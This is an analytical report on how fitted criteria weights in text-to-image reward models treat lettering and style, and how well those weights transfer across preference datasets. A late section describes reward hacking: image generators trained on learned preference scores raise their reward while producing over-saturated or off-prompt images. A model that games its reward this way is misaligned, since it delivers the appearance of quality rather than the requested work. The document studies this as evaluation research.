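The 8B list from HPDv3 is the worst of the four for posters. Neither of its two criteria on text rewards correct text. The one with a weight of 0.76 favours composition and atmosphere over literal accuracy, including the accuracy of text, if the image looks much better overall. The one with a weight of 0.61 treats a missing element of the setting as a worse failure than badly rendered text. The list therefore favours looks over spelling in the wording of its criteria as well as in their weights. Each of the two criteria must also have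 started from a pair in which Gemini-3-Flash attributed a person's choice to something other than the lettering.

In the first version of the concert-poster example, Poster A led by 0.5 on lighting and Poster B by 0.7 on spelling. With the 8B weights from HPDv3, A gains 0.5 × 1.52, or 0.76, and B gains nothing for its spelling. The Pick-a-Pic list has no identically worded lighting criterion. Its closest counterpart is for editorial or cinematic production value and has a weight of 0.78. If A led by 0.5 on that, it would gain 0.39, while B would gain 0.7 × 0.60, or 0.42, for its spelling. Other things being equal, A would win by 0.76 with the HPDv3 weights, and B would win by 0.03 with the Pick-a-Pic weights.

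The lists are less consistent on style. The 32B list from HPDv3 gives 2.03 to detailed textures, such as skin pores and fabric weaves, in all subjects and settings. It gives 1.31 to textures that match the prompt's description, and only 0.24 to capturing a requested artist's style or genre. The 32B list from Pick-a-Pic has more criteria tied to a particular medium. Watercolours should be luminous and not muddy (0.72), and glass sculptures should show refraction and varying thickness (1.70). But it also includes a criterion for professional photography standards, including sharp focus and catchlights in the eyes (0.95). The 8B list from Pick-a-Pic gives 0.45 to requested artists and media, and 0.25 to keeping style words from displacing the subject. In the 8B list from HPDv3, one criterion (0.74) puts traditional aesthetics ahead of a requested style if following the style would cause a technical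 failure.

Such weights can conflict, for example, when a prompt asks for a fox in the flat style of an old travel poster. Image F is flat, as requested, and image P looks like a photograph. The scores below are invented, and the weights come from the 32B list fitted on HPDv3.

| Criterion | F | P | Score difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, realistic textures | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 2.03 | −1.42 |
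| Texture matches the description in the prompt | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.7 | 1.31 | +0.92 |
| Requested artist's style or genre | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.8 | 0.24 | +0.19 |

The sum is −0.32, so the model predicts that 42% of people will choose the flat fox, although it is the one that follows the request. If the judge decides that the prompt describes no texture and passes both images on the second criterion, the prediction falls to 23%. A style weight of 0.64 would make the first case a draw. The remaining criteria might also put the flat fox ahead, since it could well be better on colour palette or recognisability.

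### Reading a weight as importance

Each weight in the list describes how one feature relates to preference while all the other features stay constant, so the list is not necessarily a ranking of what people care about. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, part of the documentation for scikit-learn, the software library that Kao and colleagues used for the regression, explains this reading of a coefficient. A correlation measures how a feature and preference vary together when the other features also vary, and it can differ widely from the weight. In VisionReward's table, "not blurry" has a higher correlation with preference than "not empty" (0.284 against 0.205) but about a ninth of its weight (0.065 against 0.583). The answer on perfect hands has a slightly negative correlation (−0.015) and a positive weight (0.072).

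The divergence is large here because an image that is good in one respect tends to be good in others. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) reports that people's overall ratings of generated images correlate strongly with every attribute studied except the presence of the requested objects, and that many attributes correlate strongly with one another. GPT-4o's attribute ratings showed no comparably strong correlations. How weight is divided among related criteria may therefore depend on which model is judging, even with the same people and images.

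Several related criteria can have a large combined weight even when each one's weight is modest. In the 8B list from HPDv3, lighting has the largest single weight, at 1.52, but the three criteria for high resolution or sharp detail add up to 2.28 (1.05, 0.84 and 0.39). In the 32B list from HPDv3, four criteria deal with texture, and together they make up 37% of the total weight. Adding up related weights gives a better idea of which qualities matter most in a list, although somebody has to decide which criteria belong together.

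The opposite problem is a missing criterion. The L1 penalty tends to keep one of several near-duplicates and drop the rest, so a missing criterion may still be covered by one with different wording. That doesn't explain the missing spelling rule in the 8B list from HPDv3, because no other criterion there rewards correct text. Gemini-3-Flash may never have proposed a plain spelling rule, or the regression may have dropped one because too few pairs differed on it or because its weight was negative. Only a negative weight would suggest that people in the source data chose against correct spelling, and even then correlation with other criteria could be the cause. Kao and colleagues publish only the criteria that were kept, so readers can't tell which of these happened.

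The algorithm discards negative weights only after the fit, so a positive weight that was partly offsetting one of them keeps its size. The reward model uses the published weights, but they may not be the best fit for the published criteria alone.

The two judges may also spread their scores differently, so their weights are not directly comparable. The weights add up to 10.7 and 11.7 in the two HPDv3 lists and to about 9.8 and 14.4 in the two Pick-a-Pic lists. So the fall in the weight on accurate text from 0.60 to 0.41 between the Pick-a-Pic lists doesn't show that accurate text counts for less with the larger judge. Dividing by the total helps a little, and gives accurate text about 6% of the weight in the 8B list and 3% in the 32B list. A better measure would multiply each weight by the typical score difference on that criterion, but the lists don't include those differences.

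Reward components with equal weights on a common scale can still have unequal effects. *GDB-Reward* (2026) describes a reward for graphic design with hand-chosen weights of a third each for perceptual quality, spatial accuracy and rendering fidelity. Rendering fidelity includes how accurately software can read the text in the image. Leaving it out of training lowered the overall result from 0.530 to 0.491, while leaving out spatial accuracy lowered it only to 0.523.

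A low weight can also reflect poor measurement, because random errors in a judge's scores usually push the weight towards zero. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested a similar problem in text, asking whether people who said they valued an attribute gave it more weight when rating AI-written answers. The average relationship was 0.00 when simple text measures stood in for the attributes, but 0.85 with aggregate profiles of the same attributes. VisionReward's judge was correct 64% of the time about whether details were realistic, so poor measurement could explain some of the missing weight on realism.

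### How uncertain the weights are

Kao and colleagues give no margins of error for their weights, although each list comes from only 256 pairs. A rough lower limit is easy to calculate for an ordinary logistic regression without a penalty:

standard error ≥ 2 / √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₘ²)

Here the d's are the score differences on one criterion across the m pairs. If six pairs differ in spelling, each by the full 1, the standard error is at least 0.82, which is larger than the weight of 0.60 on requested strings. A lighting criterion that separates the images by 0.3 in all 256 pairs would have a standard error of at least 0.42, and correlation with other criteria would raise it. The L1 penalty reduces random error but biases the estimates towards zero.

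The criteria are also uncertain. Round 3 did best on the validation pairs for both HPDv3 lists, and round 6 did best for both Pick-a-Pic lists, but a different validation sample could have selected another round with different criteria.

Some of the weights are hard to explain by the wording of their criteria. The criterion on glass sculptures has a weight of 1.70. If the other criteria left the relevant pairs at even odds, a weight that large would require at least seven pairs in which the chosen image scored better on this criterion by the full 1. Fewer would be enough if the other criteria favoured the wrong image, but it seems unlikely that a sample of 256 pairs chosen for variety included that many glass sculptures. The judge probably scored the two images differently in pairs without any glass, despite the instruction to pass both, so the criterion may partly reward a general impression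 of quality. The same could be true of a criterion on lettering.

### Comparing the lists for signs of a shift

The two 8B lists seem to suggest that the importance of lettering depends on the source data. With the same judge and procedure, HPDv3 produced no criterion that rewards correct text, while Pick-a-Pic produced one with the fourth-largest weight and put another criterion about letters at the top. One possible explanation is that Pick-a-Pic's users, who typed their own prompts, cared more about the words they requested.

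The 32B lists do not support that conclusion. If anything, the order is reversed, with avoiding garbled text at 4.7% of the total weight in the HPDv3 list and correct, legible text at 2.8% in the Pick-a-Pic list. Each list is based on so few pairs that chance could account for either result. The criteria also differ in content, since an image can avoid garbled text by containing no text. No criterion is worded the same way in any two of the lists, so no single weight can be compared across the datasets.

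A proper test of whether the weights shift would require fitting them twice with the same criteria and the same judge, once on general pairs and once on posters. The published tables include only the general fit. VisionReward's image model has no weight on lettering, so its poster fit would also need a new question about lettering.

It would also need more than one criterion for lettering. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had ten professional designers compare images made for design prompts such as flyers, logos and posters. Interviews with designers led to two criteria for typography. One covers whether the requested text is present and correctly spelled, and the other covers craft, meaning font choice, spacing, alignment and the hierarchy of sizes. AutoRubric-T2I's criteria deal almost entirely with the first, so a poster could have every word right in an ugly, badly spaced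 font and lose no marks on those criteria. The TASTE data cannot supply the missing weights because Zhu and colleagues collected the judgments for each criterion on a different set of 80 prompts, so no designer's overall choice can be compared with that designer's ratings of typography, colour and layout for the same images.

A table of weights makes it possible to calculate how far a weight would have to move before a ranking changed. *DesignTaste* (2026) does this for a benchmark that compares AI-generated designs with award-winning ones. Its default score gives creative originality 30% of the weight. On posters, the system ArtArk has a higher average score than the award-winning works until the weight on originality exceeds about 43.3%, with the other four weights kept in proportion. On the benchmark's second collection, called ADC, the limit is 35.7%. Raising the weight by six percentage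 points would therefore reverse the result on ADC, but reversing it on posters would take more than thirteen. These limits imply that ArtArk's deficit in originality is about 1.3 times its combined lead on the other four dimensions for posters, and 1.8 times for ADC.

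## How well do fitted weights predict preferences on other prompts?

Without a second set of weights fitted on posters, the closest available tests measure how well a reward model fitted on one general dataset predicts people's choices in another.

### From one general dataset to another

Kao and colleagues tested the HPDv3 and Pick-a-Pic versions of AutoRubric-T2I on the official test pairs of both datasets, with Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini-3-Flash as judges. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the higher-reward image is the one a person chose, so guessing would score 50%.

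| Judge | Fitted on | Accuracy on HPDv3 | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HPDv3 | 63.9% | 61.7% |
| 8B | Pick-a-Pic | 61.5% | 63.2% |
| 32B | HPDv3 | 65.1% | 63.1% |
| 32B | Pick-a-Pic | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | HPDv3 | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Pick-a-Pic | 66.8% | 70.3% |

In all six comparisons, the version fitted on the same dataset as the test pairs scores higher, by 2.4 to 3.2 points on HPDv3 and 1.3 to 1.8 points on Pick-a-Pic.

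The test sets contain 34,344 pairs for HPDv3 and 12,864 for Pick-a-Pic, so the accuracies have standard errors of about 0.3 and 0.4 points respectively. Even if the errors of the two versions were independent, a difference of more than 0.7 points on HPDv3 or 1.2 on Pick-a-Pic would be unlikely to arise from the choice of test pairs alone. But a different 256 source pairs could have produced a different list, and Kao and colleagues report only one result for each combination. The three judges aren't independent repetitions either if they all used the same source pairs.

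A loss of two or three points matters because fitting doesn't gain much more than that. Kao and colleagues also showed each judge both images and asked which was better, without any criteria or weights. The next table gives each fitted version's lead over this unaided judge. Its last column is for a third set of test pairs, Multimodal RewardBench 2, which the next subsection describes.

| Judge | Fitted on | Lead on the same dataset | Lead on the other dataset | Lead on Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
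|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HPDv3 | +3.5 | −0.5 | +3.1 |
| 8B | Pick-a-Pic | +1.0 | +1.1 | +3.0 |
| 32B | HPDv3 | +2.5 | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| 32B | Pick-a-Pic | +1.1 | −0.1 | +3.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | HPDv3 | +4.4 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Pick-a-Pic | 0.0 | +1.2 | +0.6 |

With all three judges, the criteria and weights from HPDv3 predict Pick-a-Pic choices slightly worse than the judge does on its own. Those from Pick-a-Pic still beat the judge alone on HPDv3 by about one point with the 8B and Gemini judges. Moving to another general dataset can therefore erase the whole gain from fitting.

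The comparison is a little unfair to the fitted versions, because the unaided judge compares the two images side by side while AutoRubric-T2I scores them one at a time. When the unaided 8B judge also scores images one at a time, it gets 58.8% on Pick-a-Pic and 55.6% on HPDv3, counting each tie as half a correct answer. Both fitted versions are more accurate than that on both datasets.

The datasets differ in who judged the images and which generators made them, as well as in their prompts, so it is also unclear how much of the loss comes from the prompts. The two versions differ in both their criteria and their weights.

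### Newer generators and harder prompts

Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 preference pairs for each of four tasks, including text-to-image generation, for *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. The image-generation prompts come from five existing benchmarks, and the images from recent generators such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX. Nine AI judges compared each pair in both orders, and the team discarded pairs on which at least 90% of these judgments agreed. Three professional annotators rated each of the other pairs. The team then removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference, which left about half. Agreement between annotators on the remaining image-generation pairs is 95.3%.

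People therefore mostly agree on these pairs, while AI judges don't. If one poster has a garbled headline that every judge detects, and no strengths to offset it, the first step probably removes the pair. The remaining lettering pairs are more likely to involve a subtle mistake or a conflict between lettering and some other quality. Weights matter most when qualities conflict, so the filter may make the benchmark more useful for testing them.

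With the 8B judge, AutoRubric-T2I scores 62.5% when fitted on HPDv3 and 62.4% when fitted on Pick-a-Pic, a difference of one pair in 1,000. Kao and colleagues measured 59.4% for HPSv3 and 59.8% for UnifiedReward, both learned reward models, while Hu and colleagues measured 60.2% for HPSv3. Each of these figures has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so AutoRubric-T2I's lead of roughly three points could be partly luck. The larger judges score higher, with 65.4% and 67.7% for the 32B model and 70.8% and 71.4% for Gemini-3-Flash.

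The fitted lists lose much less accuracy than HPSv3 on the new benchmark. HPSv3 gets 74.0% on test pairs from HPDv3, its own training dataset, and 14.6 points less on the new benchmark. The two 8B lists lose 1.4 and 0.8 points relative to the datasets on which they were fitted. Hu and colleagues suggest that several learned reward models do poorly because their training images came from much older generators. AutoRubric-T2I leaves the judge unchanged and fits only about twenty weights, so it learns less from the dataset it is fitted on. This limits its accuracy on that dataset, but probably also keeps its accuracy from falling as far on others.

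The two 8B lists have nearly equal totals, but their results differ by prompt source. The HPDv3 list is ahead by 4.5 points on prompts from WISE and by 4.3 on those from RealUnify, while the Pick-a-Pic list is ahead by 2.3 on the larger group from EvalMuse. Such differences can cancel out in the total even if the lists rank many individual pairs differently.

### The subset closest to lettering and style

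The 278 pairs from OneIG-Bench, out of 1,000 in total, are the most relevant to posters and stylised images. OneIG-Bench tests text rendering and stylisation along with several other abilities. The published results don't show how many of the 278 pairs involve lettering or a requested style, so the figures below are for all 278.

| Judge | Unaided | Fitted on HPDv3 | Fitted on Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|
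| 8B | 62.8% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| 32B | 68.3% | 67.3% | 68.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.9% |

Both 8B lists do better here than on the benchmark as a whole. Only the Pick-a-Pic list rewards correct text, so it should have a clear advantage if lettering decided many of these pairs. But it gets 184 pairs right, and the HPDv3 list gets 187. Probably lettering decides few of the pairs, or other differences between the lists offset that advantage.

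The subset is also too small to show a moderate effect. Suppose the preference depends on lettering in 60 of the 278 pairs, and poor weights lower accuracy on those 60 by 20 percentage points. The weights would then get 12 more pairs wrong, lowering accuracy on the whole subset by 4.3 points. The difference between two accuracies measured on 278 pairs has a standard error of up to 4 points, so this loss would be hard to distinguish from chance.

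With Gemini-3-Flash, OneIG-Bench is the only subset on which both fitted versions score clearly below the unaided judge. Poor weights for lettering or style could cause this. However, the deficits of 1.9 and 1.3 points are about five and four pairs, so they are weak evidence.

This benchmark's annotators rated text rendering separately whenever an image contained text, so anyone with access to those ratings could calculate accuracy on just the pairs with lettering.

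The image-editing task in the same benchmark includes 114 pairs that are closer to poster design. The instructions ask for things like a poster, comic or slide about an object in a photograph, with 10 to 50 words of text. Qwen3-VL-8B agrees with people on 76.3% of these pairs, compared with 61.7% of all editing pairs, and GPT-5 agrees on 83.3%, compared with 73.8%. The judges were told what to consider, including text rendering, but were given no fixed weights. People's preferences about designs with a lot of text seem fairly predictable, at least when a judge can compare two designs directly and vary how much weight it gives the text. Kao and colleagues did not test their lists on the editing pairs, so it is unknown how close a fixed set of weights would come to this level of agreement.

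### How much the weights contribute

Kao and colleagues also ran an ablation, adding the parts of the system one at a time to find out what each contributes. They started from AutoRule, an earlier method that extracts criteria from a model's explanations of people's choices and weights them equally. The judge throughout was Qwen3-VL-8B, and the table gives accuracy on the image-generation task of Multimodal RewardBench 2.

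| Version | Source: HPDv3 | Source: Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRule, equal weights | 59.1% | 56.4% |
| Fitted weights, negative ones allowed | 59.2% | 56.8% |
| Positive weights only | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| More rounds of new criteria, from random pairs | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| New criteria from misranked pairs instead | 61.3% | 61.0% |
| More varied source pairs | 62.5% | 62.4% |

Replacing equal weights with selected positive weights adds 1.0 point for HPDv3 and 1.8 for Pick-a-Pic. The later steps, which mainly improve the criteria, add another 2.4 and 4.2. Weighting accounts for about 30% of the total improvement in both cases.

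This split is approximate. The L1 penalty removes some criteria as well as weighting the rest, so part of the first gain comes from dropping poor criteria. The later steps refit the weights whenever the list changes, so their gains don't come only from wording. With 1,000 test pairs, a gain of one point is smaller than the standard error of either accuracy.

The larger test sets from HPDv3 and Pick-a-Pic give steadier figures and allow a more specific test of transfer. If fitting had captured preferences specific to the source dataset, selected positive weights should improve accuracy more on test pairs from that dataset than on pairs from the other.

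| Source of criteria and weights | Test pairs | Equal weights | Positive weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv3 | HPDv3 | 62.8% | 63.4% | +0.6 |
| HPDv3 | Pick-a-Pic | 61.1% | 62.2% | +1.1 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Pick-a-Pic | 59.8% | 60.4% | +0.6 |
| Pick-a-Pic | HPDv3 | 57.5% | 58.3% | +0.8 |

The gains are no larger on the dataset used to fit the weights than on the other. They are slightly smaller, but differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Both versions presumably start this step from the same candidate criteria, so it is the closest the published results come to testing the weights alone. The benefit of the weights does seem to transfer, but both datasets are general, so this doesn't show that the weights suit posters.

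Most of the loss between datasets in the first table must therefore come from something else, probably the criteria. If so, the equal-weight versions should already do better on their own dataset. On HPDv3, the AutoRule criteria from HPDv3 lead those from Pick-a-Pic by 5.3 points. On Pick-a-Pic, the criteria from Pick-a-Pic trail by 1.3 points, because the HPDv3 list is better overall. Averaging 5.3 and −1.3 cancels that overall difference and leaves an advantage of 2.0 points for testing criteria on the dataset they came from. The same calculation for the finished AutoRubric-T2I gives (2.4 + 1.5) / 2, or 1.95 points. With the 8B judge, then, the whole advantage is present before anyone fits a weight.

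Gemini-3-Flash shows the same pattern, with 2.15 points for equal weights and 2.25 for the finished system. With the 32B judge, however, the figure rises from −0.8 to 2.2, so either the weights or the newer criteria must have tied the system more closely to its source. Equal weights are not entirely neutral either, because how often a topic appears in the list of criteria depends on the source pairs. If five of twenty criteria are about sharpness, sharpness gets a quarter of the total weight.

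Allowing negative weights helps very little. It improves on equal weights by 0.1 and 0.4 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2, and the changes on the two larger test sets range from −0.6 to +0.2. A likely reason is that 256 pairs are too few for so many candidate criteria, so the negative weights mostly fit noise, which the positive-only constraint removes. Kao and colleagues instead attribute the result to negative weights being hard to interpret, which seems less likely because a regression can predict well without being interpretable.

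The ablation compares the two constraints only on mixed data, where a negative weight on, say, realistic detail would rarely be useful. Such a weight could still help with pixel art, so the ablation is no evidence that stylised prompts don't need negative weights.

### Text and style in image editing

*EDITREWARD* (2025) tests text and style separately in image editing, where a program changes an existing picture according to a written instruction. Wu, Jiang and colleagues trained a reward model on more than 200,000 preference pairs of edited images. The model averages two scores, one for how well an edit follows the instruction and one for how good the result looks. They tested it on expert-annotated pairs, 253 of text edits and 185 of style changes.

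| Model | Text pairs | Style pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditReward | 47.8% | 45.4% | 46.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 35.8% | 41.7% |

Whether these accuracies beat guessing depends on how the test treats ties, which Wu and colleagues do not specify. If every pair has a winner, guessing gets 50% and both models do worse. If "equally good" is a third possible answer, guessing gets about a third. The second reading is more plausible because random guessing scores between 26% and 33% on the paper's other two-image tests. Under that reading, EditReward is well above chance.

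Percentages from tests with different rules aren't comparable, and the treatment of ties can make a large difference. In Kao and colleagues' results, the unaided 8B judge gets 26.5% on Multimodal RewardBench 2 when it scores images one at a time and ties count as wrong, but 58.0% if each tie counts as half right.

EditReward scores between 56% and 66% on the paper's other two-image tests, so text and style seem to be harder for it. It beats GPT-4o on text by only about six pairs. Its 9.6-point lead on style is larger, but with 185 pairs it is still just within the range chance could produce.

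Wu and colleagues describe both categories as out-of-distribution, which fits the photographs better than the tasks. The test photographs came from Open Images, which they had not used for training, but the training data already included text replacement and style transfer, such as turning a picture into a woodblock print in the manner of Hokusai. A lack of such examples therefore can't explain the low accuracy. The test is also weak evidence about fitted weights, because the formula gives equal weight to just two scores and has no separate criterion for lettering. A poor result could equally come from the scores themselves. For example, the researchers found that EditReward sometimes gives high scores to edits with excessively bright or saturated colours.

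### VisionReward's fall from HPDv2 to MonetBench

VisionReward, which puts weights on explicit questions, is much less accurate on MonetBench than on HPDv2. Xu and colleagues report 81.7% accuracy on test pairs from HPDv2, which supplied more than half of the pairs used to fit the weights. On MonetBench, their own benchmark, accuracy is 59.5% without ties and 51.8% on a measure that includes them. Other models' accuracy falls by similar amounts, so the drop alone doesn't show that the weights fail to transfer to new prompts.

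| Model | HPDv2 | MonetBench, without ties | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionReward | 81.7% | 59.5% | 22.2 |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 55.6% | 27.7 |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 57.6% | 22.2 |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 56.5% | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 52.7% | 24.8 |
| VQAScore | 69.7% | 56.5% | 13.2 |

GPT-4o is the most useful comparison because it is a general-purpose model with no weights fitted to HPDv2. It still falls further than VisionReward, so much of the drop must come from MonetBench being harder.

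Prompts are unlikely to be the main reason, because the MonetBench prompts imitate those of three datasets, two of which also supplied the pairs used to fit the weights. The images differ more, since HPDv2 contains images from several older generators and all the MonetBench images come from SDXL, a newer one. Two images from the same generator tend to be closer in quality, which makes it harder to choose between them. In Hu and colleagues' benchmark, Qwen3-VL-32B's choices match people's on 71.0% of image pairs from different generators but only 59.1% of pairs from the same one.

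A model can also struggle to rank images from a newer generator if most of them reach the top of its scale. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (Gambashidze, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to predict people's absolute ratings of older images. It gave most images from newer generators the top score and could hardly rank them. VisionReward's yes/no questions could have the same problem if the judge answers yes to nearly all of them for both images in a pair.

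MonetBench would be a poor test of lettering in any case. If the 500 image pairs in this comparison follow the benchmark's mix of prompts, about 12 come from writing prompts and about 94 from prompts on style and format. Xu and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for either group.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these tests keeps the criteria fixed and compares source weights with in-domain weights on typography-heavy or stylised prompts. AutoRubric-T2I compares whole lists of criteria, EditReward has no fitted weights, and VisionReward's two benchmarks differ more in images than in prompts.

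Most of what this comparison needs already exists. The main expense would be collecting enough preference pairs for posters, including some held out for testing. Suppose the two sets of weights disagree on 15% of the test pairs, and the in-domain weights are right in two thirds of those cases. The in-domain weights would then be 5 points more accurate, and detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 470 test pairs. Lettering and style would each need about that many, since a gain on one could hide a loss on the other.

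## What happens when an image generator is trained on weights fitted elsewhere?

Training an image generator with a wrong reward weight changes the generator and so affects every image it makes afterwards, whereas using that weight to select among existing images can only lead to the wrong choice. Kao and colleagues trained a generator on their fitted weights and reported what happened to its lettering and its handling of style.

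### How training magnifies an error

Kao and colleagues used an algorithm called Flow-GRPO. At each step the generator makes 24 images for each of 48 prompts. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm compares each image with the others made for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm then makes images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, subject to the usual penalty on drift.

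Doubling every weight has no effect here, because the division cancels it. The advantages depend only on the ratios between weights and on how much the 24 images differ on each criterion. Suppose the weights are 1.5 on lighting and 0.4 on spelling, as in the concert-poster example, and the two scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A poster one standard deviation above average in lighting then gains 0.97 in advantage, compared with 0.26 for the same lead in spelling. If the spelling scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 instead, the gains are 0.68 for lighting and 0.73 for spelling. If all 24 posters get the same spelling score because the generator garbles the name every time, spelling has no effect at any weight. A generator that spells a name correctly 2% of the time will produce no correct poster in 62% of groups of 24, although the judge may still give some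 near misses partial credit.

The division also makes tiny differences count as much as large ones. Four images with rewards of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 get exactly the same advantages as four with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. Reward models often give similar images nearly equal scores, so a slight bias towards, say, bright colours can decide which images the training reinforces. When Wang and colleagues trained on HPSv2, an earlier version of HPSv3, the colours became over-saturated. With UnifiedReward, the images turned unnaturally dark while the reward kept rising. The team replaced the score with the share of comparisons an image wins against the rest of its group, and report that text rendering improved by 12.69%. Lettering can therefore change a good deal with the training method, even if the reward weights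 stay the same.

Small errors also build up over many training steps. If a generator starts out equally likely to make a lavish poster or a plain one, and each step raises the odds of a lavish one by 1%, the odds after 500 steps are about 145 to 1. The penalty on drift would slow this shift without changing its direction.

### Damage from single learned scores

When the reward rises but the images get worse, the problem is usually called reward hacking. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the one-billion- and seven-billion-parameter versions of the generator Janus-Pro. They used four rewards: HPS, which predicts human preference; the object detector Grounding DINO; a model that judges whether an image matches its prompt; and the sum of the first two. Training ran for about 3,000 steps, but with HPS the measurements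 began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

Each reward mostly improved the measures most similar to it. Training on HPS raised aesthetic scores but lowered scores for getting the requested objects right, and produced vivid, over-saturated pictures. Training on the detector or the prompt-matching model produced simple scenes built around the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores.

The effect of HPS training depended on how good the generator already was. On WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, it raised the larger model's aesthetic score from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency with the prompt from 0.434 to 0.416. The smaller model started lower on all three measures and improved on each. Adding the detector to HPS eliminated the larger model's declines in realism and consistency on this benchmark.

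The sum of two rewards did not remove malformed objects such as duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets, which appeared under all four rewards. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with such a fault. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, and the best of the eight existing models they tested reached 68%, with ties counting as half. If none of the components in a sum can detect a fault, no choice of weights, fitted or not, will penalise it. Hong and colleagues did not test fitted weights or measure lettering or requested styles separately.

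Kao and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, and trained it separately on six rewards. Two were the learned scores HPSv3 and PickScore. Two used AutoRule, with equally weighted written criteria from HPDv3 or Pick-a-Pic, and two used the finished AutoRubric-T2I lists with their fitted weights. The judge was always Qwen3-VL-8B. The training prompts followed the distribution of Pick-a-Pic, and they did not adjust the weights for training.

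They tested the results on two benchmarks. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 600 prompts on themes that include posters, logos and illustration, each in a short and a long version. Gemini-2.5-Pro answers yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it has the requested style or whether the text is accurate and readable. *TIIF-Bench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also tests style and text with short and long prompts, but its text score gives partial credit. Each cell in the table shows the short-prompt score followed by the long-prompt score, in per cent.

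| Reward used in training | UniGenBench++ style | UniGenBench++ text | TIIF-Bench style | TIIF-Bench text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 87.6 / 91.7 | 15.5 / 9.2 | 70.0 / 63.3 | 45.7 / 30.3 |
| HPSv3 | 81.2 / 82.7 | 17.2 / 10.3 | 76.7 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 50.7 |
| PickScore | 84.8 / 86.7 | 13.8 / 10.3 | 66.7 / 60.0 | 61.1 / 48.4 |
| HPDv3 criteria, equal weights | 90.2 / 91.4 | 10.3 / 8.7 | 80.0 / 73.3 | 55.2 / 49.8 |
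| Pick-a-Pic criteria, equal weights | 88.2 / 89.9 | 16.7 / 9.2 | 66.7 / 63.3 | 64.2 / 43.9 |
| HPDv3 criteria, fitted weights | 90.0 / 90.7 | 16.7 / 12.5 | 77.3 / 73.3 | 65.2 / 49.8 |
| Pick-a-Pic criteria, fitted weights | 90.4 / 93.5 | 14.1 / 10.9 | 70.0 / 66.7 | 69.7 / 54.8 |

The clearest loss is in the UniGenBench++ style scores. Training on HPSv3 lowered them by 6.4 points on short prompts and 9.0 on long ones, and training on PickScore lowered them by 2.8 and 5.0. The benchmark has 1,814 questions on short English prompts, with four images per question. If style makes up an average share of these questions, each short-prompt style score covers about 700 judgments and has a standard error of roughly 1.1 to 1.5 points. On that estimate, HPSv3's losses are unlikely to be due to chance, but PickScore's 2.8-point loss could be.

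The TIIF-Bench style scores can't confirm this. Thirteen of the fourteen scores are multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each is based on only about 30 prompts. If so, HPSv3's gain of 6.7 points on short prompts and its loss of 6.6 on long ones would each reflect a difference of two prompts.

Kao and colleagues also give an example in which the prompt asks for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator adds a person the prompt doesn't mention, yet the image still scores highly on HPSv3.

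These losses show that a single score learned from general preference data can damage style when used as a reward in training, but not that a weighted list fitted to the same kind of data would do so.

### What the fitted weights did

Training with the fitted lists did no clear damage to the generator's scores on text or style. We can compare the trained and original generators on these two abilities 16 times, across two lists, two benchmarks and two prompt lengths. The trained generator scored higher in 13 comparisons and the same in one. It scored lower in the other two, by 1.0 point on style and 1.4 points on text, and both differences are small enough to be chance.

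Most of the protection against style losses seems to come from having written criteria at all. On UniGenBench++, the HPDv3 criteria with equal weights kept style at 90.2% and 91.4%, compared with 90.0% and 90.7% for the finished HPDv3 list. The fitted weights therefore don't explain why the list avoided HPSv3's losses.

The source data may have mattered. For HPDv3, the finished list never did better on style than equal weights (the differences were −0.2, −0.7, −2.7 and 0 points). For Pick-a-Pic, it did better all four times, by 2.2 to 3.6 points. This fits the published lists for the 8B judge, where only the Pick-a-Pic list has a criterion for requested artists and media. But the finished lists also use different criteria from the equal-weight versions, and Kao and colleagues report one training run for each reward, so the pattern could be accidental.

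Text allows a more direct test, because only the Pick-a-Pic list rewards correct text. If that criterion matters in training, the Pick-a-Pic list should produce better lettering than the HPDv3 list. Its lettering scores are higher on TIIF-Bench, by 4.5 points on short prompts and 5.0 on long ones, but lower on UniGenBench++, by 2.6 and 1.6 points.

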